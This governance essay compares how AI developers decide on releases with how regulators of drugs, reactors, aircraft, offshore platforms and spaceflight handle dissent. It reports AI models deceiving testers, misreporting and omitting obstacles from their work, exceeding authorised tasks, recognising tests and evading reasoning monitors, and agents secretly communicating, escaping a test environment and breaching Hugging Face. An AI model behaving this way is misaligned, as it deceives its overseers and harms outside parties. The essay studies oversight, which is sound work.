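In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and other organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

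Anthropic's system card for the model stated that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The company's leaders chose it based on what the tests had found, which is encouraging because a policy written in advance will never cover every danger. But the company can also reverse the restriction without breaking a rule. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before staff could use an early version widely. The review is short, but it takes place at a stage that release reviews miss. The company presented the restriction as its own decision, and its directors' role is unclear.

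OpenAI used a more formal process for its restricted release of GPT-6 Astra in September because the Critical threshold, according to the company, required stronger safeguards. OpenAI has not confirmed who made the final decision.

The restriction dealt with cyberattacks by customers but did less about another known weakness, the difficulty of monitoring Astra. Before the release, Not For Private Gain repeated a rumour that a new technique had made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. It argued that OpenAI could hardly justify such a trade-off so soon after an incident in which monitoring had failed. The technique remains unconfirmed, but OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Somebody at OpenAI evidently judged this acceptable, and the public does not know who or why.

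Restricting a release is also the easiest way for a company to be cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI could still earn money from their models, and announcing that a model is too powerful for general use attracts attention from customers and investors. The safety concerns may have been sincere, but these two decisions are weaker evidence that safety reports influence companies than a cancelled launch would be.

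### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

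Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to shelve the model to the press and said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the news on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it that day. Neither Rai nor Ray identifies who made the decision, which could have been Altman, a delegate or the board committee. It is also unclear whether anyone argued for releasing the model.

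Still, OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product shortly before its developer conference is the best public evidence that test results can stop a launch at the company. It cited specific findings about the model's behaviour. However, OpenAI was already under pressure, and a company under less scrutiny might have weighed the same results differently. An incident on 20 September had led it to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI said this pause had hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported.

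The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, makes the decision harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the one already on the market. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released to customers at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

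One of Jain's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which had a related weakness. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring. But Jain did not say what score would have been good enough, so an outsider cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI had relaxed it.

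thezvi praised OpenAI for reporting these results plainly, but argued that similar alignment scores mean less if the model is better at recognising tests. That is right, and it should have made the case for release harder to argue. A director who had seen the report on GPT-6.1 could have asked for both models' results on the same tests, side by side.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

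Release decisions at least have a procedure. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the decisions that came before this were about testing. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the warning signs from OpenAI's disclosures and other public sources:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised internal board. | A team noticed in May but did not understand the significance. |
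| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber test. | They advised that stopping the test "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. | Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. |
| 7 July | The agents soon found another way to communicate. | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests. |

Each sign was ambiguous when it appeared, and the pattern is easier to see in hindsight. But one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so the staff involved had more than one odd event to go on. OpenAI acknowledged that the programs that monitor agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so staff had to judge the danger without a tool that might have explained what the agents were doing. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible for the break-in only about a week later, after Hugging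 Face had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the board committee about any of this, only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The company also has not disclosed who decided to resume testing on 7 July. If a rule had required any unexplained contact between isolated agents to be reported to the committee's chair within a day, a director would have been told in May, about two months before the break-in.

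The California Attorney General alleges in his November lawsuit that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Better monitoring might be enough if staff missed the signs, but if they understood them and carried on, directors need to know who made that choice. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it is unclear from the number alone how many of these incidents were serious. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

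OpenAI has since tested its new monitoring system on a recording of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, since the designers knew what they were looking for. The September incident was a fairer test. When a model in training got onto the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

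In June, staff saw no need to stop the test, while in September OpenAI halted work on its most capable models. Better monitoring partly explains this change, but by then staff also knew what ignoring a warning could lead to.

### How these decisions became public

Nobody can use these cases to calculate how often safety reports change a decision, because the public hears about only some of them:

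| Decision | How the public learned of it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Test GPT-4 in India before review | A former employee spoke to a journalist, and Microsoft later confirmed it. | Microsoft |
| Release GPT-4 Turbo, allegedly without review | Journalists' reporting and a trial | Disputed |
| Release the GPT-4o update | Users complained, and OpenAI then explained. | OpenAI, but no person named |
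| Retrain Claude Opus 4 before release | Anthropic's system card | Anthropic, but role of individuals unclear |
| Delay two OpenAI models | Testimony at a trial | Board committee requested the delays |
| Restrict Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic, but role of directors unclear |
| Restrict GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI, but no person named |
| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | A newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed | OpenAI, but no person named |
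| Resume cyber tests before the break-in | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and investigations followed. | Not public |

In three of the nine cases, the company volunteered the information in an announcement or a system card, and in all three it had repaired or restricted a model. Former employees, journalists, users and the victim of an attack revealed the cases in which a warning failed. Companies are quicker to describe decisions that make them look careful, but they do not publicise all of them. The two delays at OpenAI became public only because Musk sued.

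Bad news also takes longer to become public. About a year and a half passed between the test in India and the first public report of the missing review. AI companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. The cautious decisions of 2026 are therefore likely to be better known than the careless ones, so it is too early to conclude that companies have become more responsive to warnings since 2022.

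OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 after finishing it, which shows that a company can do this despite competition. The cases also show that a favourable user test can outweigh a tester's doubts and that directors can fail to notice that a review was skipped. It is not known how common any of this is.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The framework covers incidents in which models misbehave, so it may not apply when an executive overrules an adviser.

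OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could fill part of that gap. The report, which the agreements with the attorneys general require, was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but does not appear to have come out by the end of November. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use it to explain the committee's role before the Hugging Face break-in, how executives informed the committee of incidents, and how much money and staff the committee has. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, has since become the nonprofit's second director who does not sit on the company's board. He joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements.

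The most useful addition would be a list of every model the committee reviewed, with the date the committee received the safety report, the advisory group's recommendation and the final decision. The list would include releases the committee approved without objection, because outsiders need those to judge whether two delays are many or few. OpenAI could leave out technical details that would help attackers.

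## Where an outside regulator decides: medicines, reactors and aircraft

Companies that make medicines, reactors and aircraft cannot put a new product into use until a government agency approves it. These agencies also publish far more of their reasoning than AI companies do, often including objections from their own staff. Their records show that an outside decision-maker removes one conflict of interest, but a warning can still fail to reach the person who signs the decision.

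### An Alzheimer's drug at the FDA

In 2015, the biotechnology company Biogen began two large trials of aducanumab, a drug that clears the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after an independent committee's analysis indicated that they were unlikely to meet their main goal. Later analysis suggested that the drug had slowed patients' decline in one trial, Study 302, but not in the other.

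Biogen took these conflicting results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, found that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year. An FDA statistician concluded in September 2019 that the trials did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, the joint FDA-Biogen working group stopped inviting the statisticians.

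Biogen submitted its application in July 2020. These were the main documents on the way to a decision:

| Document | Who wrote it | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Application, with the trial data | Biogen | FDA reviewers |
| Discipline reviews, such as the clinical and statistical reviews | FDA specialists in each field | The official who signs the decision |
| Briefing document | Biogen and the FDA's Office of Neuroscience | The advisory committee |
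| Summary memorandum | Billy Dunn, head of the Office of Neuroscience | Senior officials and, after approval, the public |
| Approval letter | Dunn | Biogen |

An advisory committee is a panel of outside specialists, usually with a patient representative, that discusses an application in public and votes on the FDA's questions. The company and the FDA normally give it separate briefing documents. For aducanumab, Biogen and the FDA wrote one together, which the agency had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into the company's own section. The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. Dunn decided there was no time to resolve their disagreement without postponing the meeting.

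The committee was not misled by the document. When asked whether Study 302 could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

In April 2021, a council of the FDA's own experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. Within three weeks, the agency had turned to a different legal route, accelerated approval. This allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate endpoint. Dunn had told the advisory committee the previous November that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, and in its 2018 guidance the FDA had found no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so.

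In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chairman on the day of approval. He cited the lack of new treatments since 2003 and acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval. The FDA told congressional investigators that it had also relied on data from two similar drugs, some of which had not been available in November.

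That was a legitimate reason to reconsider, but also to call the committee back, because the FDA had replaced the argument its advisers rejected with one they had never examined. Executives at an AI company could do the same if an outside reviewer rejected the company's evidence that a model lacked a dangerous ability and they then approved the release because of the model's safeguards. The reviewer should see the new argument before anyone acts on it.

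Later trials did not settle whether the FDA had been right about amyloid. A similar drug, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people, but Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials.

### What the FDA's records reveal about dissent

Three members of the advisory committee resigned over the approval of aducanumab. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to offer or pay for it, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021 and abandoned it in 2024. Doctors and insurers had checked the drug again after the regulator did. Some business customers may examine an AI model as carefully, but most users rely on the developer.

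The public also learned who had disagreed inside the agency. BioPharma Dive reported that only Sylvia Collins, the head of biostatistics, argued for rejection at the decisive meeting on 26 April. One of her reviewers, whom Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* identifies as Massie, had also recommended against approval. The FDA published its review summary and statements by two senior officials who supported approval, one of whom answered Massie's objections. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, by contrast, did not name anyone.

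In the FDA's newer review format, the executive summary describes key scientific disagreements and how officials resolved them, and an appendix includes separate reviews by staff who disagree with the conclusions or the final decision. AI companies could adopt this format with very little effort or expense.

The executive summary also contains the FDA's benefit-risk table. As set out in FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), it has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons. Its rows would need little adjustment for an AI model:

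| Row in the FDA's table | Question for a medicine | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious is the disease? | What do customers need the model for? |
| Current treatment options | How well do existing treatments work? | What can people already do with available models? |
| Benefit | What did the trials show, and for whom? | What does this model add, and for whom? |
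| Risk and risk management | What harm could it do, and what would limit that harm? | What harm could it do, and how well do the safeguards work? |

A final entry weighs these against each other. The FDA accepts more uncertainty for a serious disease without good treatments than for a mild one with several. By the same reasoning, an AI company would accept more risk to give hospitals a model that finds flaws in their systems than to improve a general chatbot.

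The comparison is limited because most of a medicine's risks fall on the patient who takes it, and a doctor can weigh them for that patient. The worst AI harms would fall on people who never used the model. Opioid painkillers are a closer parallel because the FDA also considers the risk of addiction and overdose among people other than the intended patients. It can refuse to approve a drug that would help some patients but do more harm overall.

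### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Aducanumab was unusual because the FDA has rarely been less restrictive than its advisers. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Audrey Zhang of Yale and her colleagues examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs, devices and other medical products. They found that the FDA departed from the vote 22% of the time. It was more restrictive than its advisers in three quarters of those cases, so it was less restrictive in only about 20 of the 376.

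Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with the FDA's decisions, 262 (88%) matched. When the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it had usually approved a drug the committee opposed, which seems to contradict Zhang's result.

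Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang's team followed each case for one year, while Daval's also looked at what had happened by November 2022:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After a year, the FDA had approved only eight of the 66 drugs its advisers opposed. By late 2022 it had approved a third of those it had not sent back to a committee, often after new evidence emerged. A negative vote therefore often delayed approval rather than preventing it. Drugs approved after a negative vote typically waited 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one. An AI company that delayed a model for 700 days would no longer have a product worth releasing, so a negative opinion would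 harm it much more than it harms a drug company.

Agreement does not prove that the advisers changed the FDA's decisions. They may predict what it would have done anyway, or, as Daval and colleagues point out, the agency may arrange a committee to get the answer it wants. It could do this through temporary members, who make up about half of those who take part. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, which covers 88 meetings, temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's actions 87.5% of the time and permanent members' 80.7%. This difference could easily be due to chance.

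The FDA also chooses whether to consult its advisory committees, so it can avoid overruling them by not asking. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 it held seven and went against the vote in three (43%), compared with 16% in the previous five years, according to the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven meetings are too few to show a change of attitude, because even at the earlier rate of 16%, the FDA would go against three or more of seven votes in about one year in eleven. The fall in the number of meetings is better evidence of a change.

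A committee can also help a senior official to overrule the staff. In August 2026, the FDA approved Tudriqev, a melanoma treatment it had rejected twice. BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* reported that the reviewers wanted to reject it again and had called the data from its 140-patient trial "not interpretable". A director approved it after the advisory committee voted 10–3 in favour. The director's memo acknowledged the remaining uncertainties and cited the committee's view, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*. The memo lets outsiders judge the reasons for the decision, which they cannot do for any of the AI decisions in which someone overruled a tester.

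### Agreed endpoints and a regulator that can check the sums

The FDA has two advantages that no AI regulator has yet. A company can ask it before a trial what result would count as success, and afterwards the agency's statisticians can analyse the patients' results themselves. They therefore did not have to accept Biogen's interpretation of Study 302.

Agreement on endpoints can break down even in medicine. Capricor, which is developing a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, believed the FDA supported its analysis plan. At the committee meeting in July 2026, the two sides disagreed about which plan and even which endpoint to use, and the advisers voted 9–3 against the therapy (BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*). AI developers start with less agreement, since each picks its own tests and decides what score is good enough. A regulator could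 begin by agreeing with developers on a few endpoints for the gravest risks, such as how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack.

Checking the analysis is harder. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets all the relevant test results but as few as five sample inputs and outputs per test. Those samples might reveal a badly designed test, but officials could not recalculate the score from them. They would need the full transcripts, the grading method, access to the model with its safeguards removed, and staff who could repeat the work.

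Accelerated approval would transfer less well to AI models. The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to confirm that aducanumab helped patients. A similar condition on an AI model would have to be met within weeks, or the model would be obsolete before anyone knew whether releasing it had been a mistake.

### A reactor and a committee the law requires

Unlike the FDA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot skip its outside advisers. They sit on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress gave a permanent legal role in 1957. The committee has up to 15 members, most of them part-time specialists in fields such as reactor physics and materials. By law, it must review applications to build and operate power reactors, and it must make its reports public.

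At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for certification of a small reactor that cools itself without pumps. The application ran to about 12,000 pages. NRC staff questioned the company, audited its calculations and did some of their own. In August 2020 they completed a safety evaluation report, which explains topic by topic whether the design meets the rules. Its most important readers are the commissioners, who make the final decision.

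The advisory committee wrote to the commission's chairman separately, so the commissioners did not depend on the staff's account of its views. It had concentrated on a problem with boron, which NuScale dissolves in the cooling water to slow the nuclear reaction. In some accidents, steam would condense into water containing almost no boron, which could restart the reaction if it reached the core. NuScale changed the design to mix the water better. In July 2020, the committee supported certification but drew attention to unfinished work on the steam generators. The commissioners certified the design in January 2023 and left the steam generator question for whoever applied to build the reactor.

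Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission vote individually and publish their reasons. In 2012, the commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia by four votes to one. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to make the safety improvements prompted by the Fukushima disaster. A board safety committee could likewise receive the outside reviewer's letter directly and record how each director voted and why, without any new law.

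NuScale waited six years for the NRC to certify its reactor design, and by then it wanted to sell a more powerful version. The NRC approved that version in 2025, less than two years after accepting the application, partly because it could reuse earlier work. AI reviewers could save time in the same way, but only where the new model resembles the old one, and the effects of a change in training are harder to predict than those of a new valve or pipe.

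Many people think even reactor reviews take too long. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reduce the advisory committee's work to the minimum the law requires. The committee survived because the law sets that minimum. An AI company's advisory group or an FDA committee has much less protection from a leader who wants faster decisions.

### The change that reviewers of the 737 MAX missed

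The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. Engineers then write a safety assessment for each important system and test the aircraft on the ground and in flight. For a new version of an existing model, such as Boeing's 737 MAX, the review focuses on what has changed. Boeing applied in 2012 and received approval in March 2017.

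Congress lets the FAA delegate some checks of this evidence to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays and manages them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 such people at Boeing. Delegation gives the regulator access to expertise it could not afford to hire, but the regulator may learn only what the company chooses to report.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. At first, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the tail surface by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, required only one of the two kinds of reading, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could then activate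 it repeatedly.

Some FAA staff learned of the change, but the group that decided what pilots needed to know did not. It had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it understood that the software would almost never operate in normal flight. The FAA's decision was therefore based on an outdated description of the software. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

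Boeing's MCAS software contributed to both of the crashes behind the shareholder case. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash happened before the revision was ready. The FAA had the kind of analysis it needed before the second crash, but no rule required it to ground the aircraft when the estimated risk reached a set level.

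Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once each time the nose rose too far, and never to overpower the pilot. In December 2020, Congress also changed the approval process. Manufacturers must now disclose systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, and report significant changes to them. The FAA must approve the individual employees who check designs on its behalf, and companies face penalties for pressuring them. But in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees, for instance through decisions about their pay, which limits their independence.

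AI companies face a problem like that of MCAS when they change a model after outsiders have tested it. Each change may look small to the team that makes it. A safety report should therefore list every change since the outside tests and name someone who judged whether the results still apply. The list should go to every group that relied on the earlier description, including those who write customer instructions.

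AI lacks two of aviation's strengths. A certified aircraft keeps the same design until the regulator approves a change, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-4o and changed it back within days. Aviation also has decades of accident data, flight recorders, and investigators independent of both the manufacturer and the FAA. The FAA's analysts could estimate future crashes from a single accident because they knew how many flights the fleet had made, but nobody outside an AI company knows how many times its agents have run without escaping.

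### The dispute over licensing AI models

Supporters of licensing want a government agency to approve the most capable AI models before their developers can release them, and in some proposals before training. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued the same year that governments should learn from the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until its maker provides the required evidence.

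The best argument for an outside regulator is about incentives. A regulator would count harm to outsiders that a company may leave out of its calculations, and the company could not rewrite the regulator's rules. A licensing agency could also require the same tests of every developer, which would let a cautious company delay a model without losing customers to a careless rival. A developer that needs a licence also could not simply stop inviting outside reviewers whose findings it dislikes.

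Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because the cost of training a given model keeps falling and governments could not stop everyone who might build one. They also expected it to concentrate the industry in a few companies. Large developers can pay for lawyers and wait out long delays, but a university or a group that publishes its models freely may not be able to. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous".

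Speed is a difficulty for licensing AI models. The FDA took 11 months to decide on aducanumab, far longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. If a regulator took that long over each model, defenders would work with old tools while attackers used whatever they could steal or obtain abroad. Another objection is that licensing is premature, because an agency without agreed tests would either approve whatever companies submitted or refuse models for reasons it could not explain. The FAA's experience also suggests that an agency short of expertise would delegate the checks to the developers, and its certificate would make their judgement look like the government's.

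These objections are strong against licensing every model, but weaker against licensing only the few that reach a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level. Falling costs will eventually put today's dangerous abilities within many people's reach, but controlling the first few models that have them would give defenders time to prepare. Agreed tests are lacking partly because there is no regulator to agree them with.

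A licence for release would still come too late for dangers that arise during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. For that stage, the FDA's rule for first trials in people is a more useful model than its full review. A company sends the agency its plan and may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. An AI developer could file a safety case before a large training run or a high-risk release, and proceed after a fixed period unless the regulator objected in writing. The regulator would need enough expert staff to find a serious flaw within that period, because the developer could proceed if it received no objection.

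## Where the operator decides and independent specialists challenge

AI developers in the United States argue for releasing their own models and then decide whether the argument is good enough. Operators of nuclear sites, oil platforms, spacecraft and clinical trials also argue their own case, but they have to hear specialists who are free to object. In some of these fields, an operator that rejects the specialists' advice must explain why to someone else.

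### British nuclear sites

A company that runs a British nuclear site is responsible for the site's safety and writes its own safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects the site, but it also expects the company to challenge its own decisions.

Some of that challenge comes from employees. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) describes a team whose members do not manage the work they examine, have no stake in it and did not help develop it. They review new safety cases and can advise managers to halt an activity. The team reports to the most senior nuclear safety director, through whom it has direct access to the board. ONR suggests requiring managers to answer the team's letters of concern formally and to record their reasons if they decide not to act. Inspectors also look for hold points, which are steps that cannot go ahead until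 the team agrees, such as restarting a plant.

Members of OpenAI's safety advisory group would struggle to meet this definition of independence. They approve the threat models at the start and later judge the reports that rely on them, so they partly assess their own work.

Licence Condition 13, a standard condition of a nuclear site licence, also requires the operator to appoint a committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the operator's operations. At least five members must attend each meeting, including an independent member. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, can reject a member, and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. It expects operators to consult the committee on safety cases and on the plant changes that matter most for safety.

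The committee has no veto, and ONR does not want operators to ask the committee to approve anything, because executives should remain responsible for the decision. But the committee can advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it. The operator must promptly tell ONR "if it is intended to reject, in whole or in part, any advice" from the committee, and give its reasons. Because this duty applies as soon as the operator intends to reject the advice, ONR can learn of the disagreement before the operator acts. In guidance revised in March 2026, ONR also expects the operator to record its reasons in the minutes of the relevant board or management meeting and share them with the committee's chair, who should tell the members.

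The duty covers only advice, and a comment counts as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. The operator can reject other points without notifying anyone, so it could reject a serious objection this way if the minutes describe it as a point to consider. ONR gets the minutes, so it can catch this.

ONR's test of independence is stricter than the one AI companies apply to their evaluators. A committee member who benefits from the operator in any way beyond the committee fee is not independent, which rules out the operator's contractors and consultants. Someone from a firm that works for the operator can qualify only if effective internal barriers separate that person from the work. Under ONR's test, Faculty's staff would have to show such barriers to count as independent of Anthropic, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, has a joint business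 with Anthropic.

Operators can arrange a faster route for urgent safety proposals. ONR does not accept commercial convenience as a reason to use it, and a properly constituted meeting must still consider the proposal as soon as possible. OpenAI could put the same limits on its fast track.

None of this proves that the committees improve decisions. ONR warns its inspectors that a company can comply with the condition without having an effective committee, so inspectors sometimes attend meetings. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C Nuclear* (2019), inspectors watched the committee for that power station, then under construction, to judge how effective its challenge and advice were. An outside assessor could watch an AI company's advisory group in the same way, and would learn more from that than from reading the group's final recommendation.

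### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas escaped and exploded, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the operator, Occidental, had a permit system that should have prevented the mistake, but staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector who visited the platform the month before had not discovered this.

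Cullen concluded in 1990 that checking platforms against detailed rules was not enough. He wanted each operator to identify its own major hazards and show how it controlled them. Regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every British offshore installation, and an operator cannot run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. The operator must also reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator of a fairly safe platform must therefore still make cheap safety improvements, whereas an AI company whose model stays below its thresholds may have no rule requiring it to do more.

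Independent verification covers equipment that prevents or limits a major accident, such as gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. The operator lists these items and sets a performance standard for each, such as how quickly a valve must close. An independent specialist comments on the list and the plan for checking the items, then examines them. The operator must record any reservations the specialist has about either the list or the plan. The operator also chooses and pays the specialist. The specialist may be an employee who has not been responsible for the equipment and is sufficiently independent of those who manage it.

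AI companies could verify safeguards in a similar way. A verifier might have noticed much sooner that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were switched off on its human feedback platforms.

The evidence that the offshore regime reduced harm is encouraging but incomplete. No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since the regulations took effect in 1993. But Piper Alpha was the only one in roughly the first 25 years of production. If such disasters still occurred at random, once every 25 years on average, there would be about a 27% chance of none in 33 years.

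Smaller accidents are better evidence because there are more of them. Reported leaks of oil and gas have fallen substantially since the 1990s. But the industry also started its own safety campaign in 1997, equipment improved, and production declined, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in leaks came from safety cases.

A comparison between countries avoids some of these problems. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that, from 2004 to 2009, the offshore industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The United States did not require safety cases, while Britain did and Norway also made operators responsible for demonstrating safety. The two regions also had different kinds of platforms and working practices, so safety cases may explain only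 part of the difference.

Accepted safety cases did not keep equipment in good condition. In 2003, gas escaped through a temporary patch on a pipe inside a leg of Shell's Brent Bravo platform and killed two men. Shell pleaded guilty to safety offences, and a court fined it £900,000. Between 2004 and 2007, the regulator inspected nearly 100 installations and found that many were in poor condition. It also found that senior managers made too little use of the information they had about the problem. Verifiers had produced much of that information, but they could not make managers spend money on maintenance.

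### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA has no outside regulator for its own crewed flights. Shortly before a launch, its managers hold a flight readiness review, where engineers, safety staff and contractors report unresolved problems and certify that their part of the mission is ready.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would set the technical requirements and decide every request to depart from them, so a manager could not approve flying with a substandard part alone. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health.

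NASA also strengthened its procedure for dissent. Employees who disagree with an important decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If they file one, the two sides write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management and of the technical authority. The dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

The shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006 tested these changes. At the readiness review, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both recorded their disagreement on the readiness certificate but did not appeal. They thought that if foam damaged the shuttle, NASA might lose it but probably not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station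 and wait for rescue.

Discovery returned safely. This does not show that Griffin was right, since even a flight with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would usually return safely. But he knew who objected and why when he decided to launch, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's last launch.

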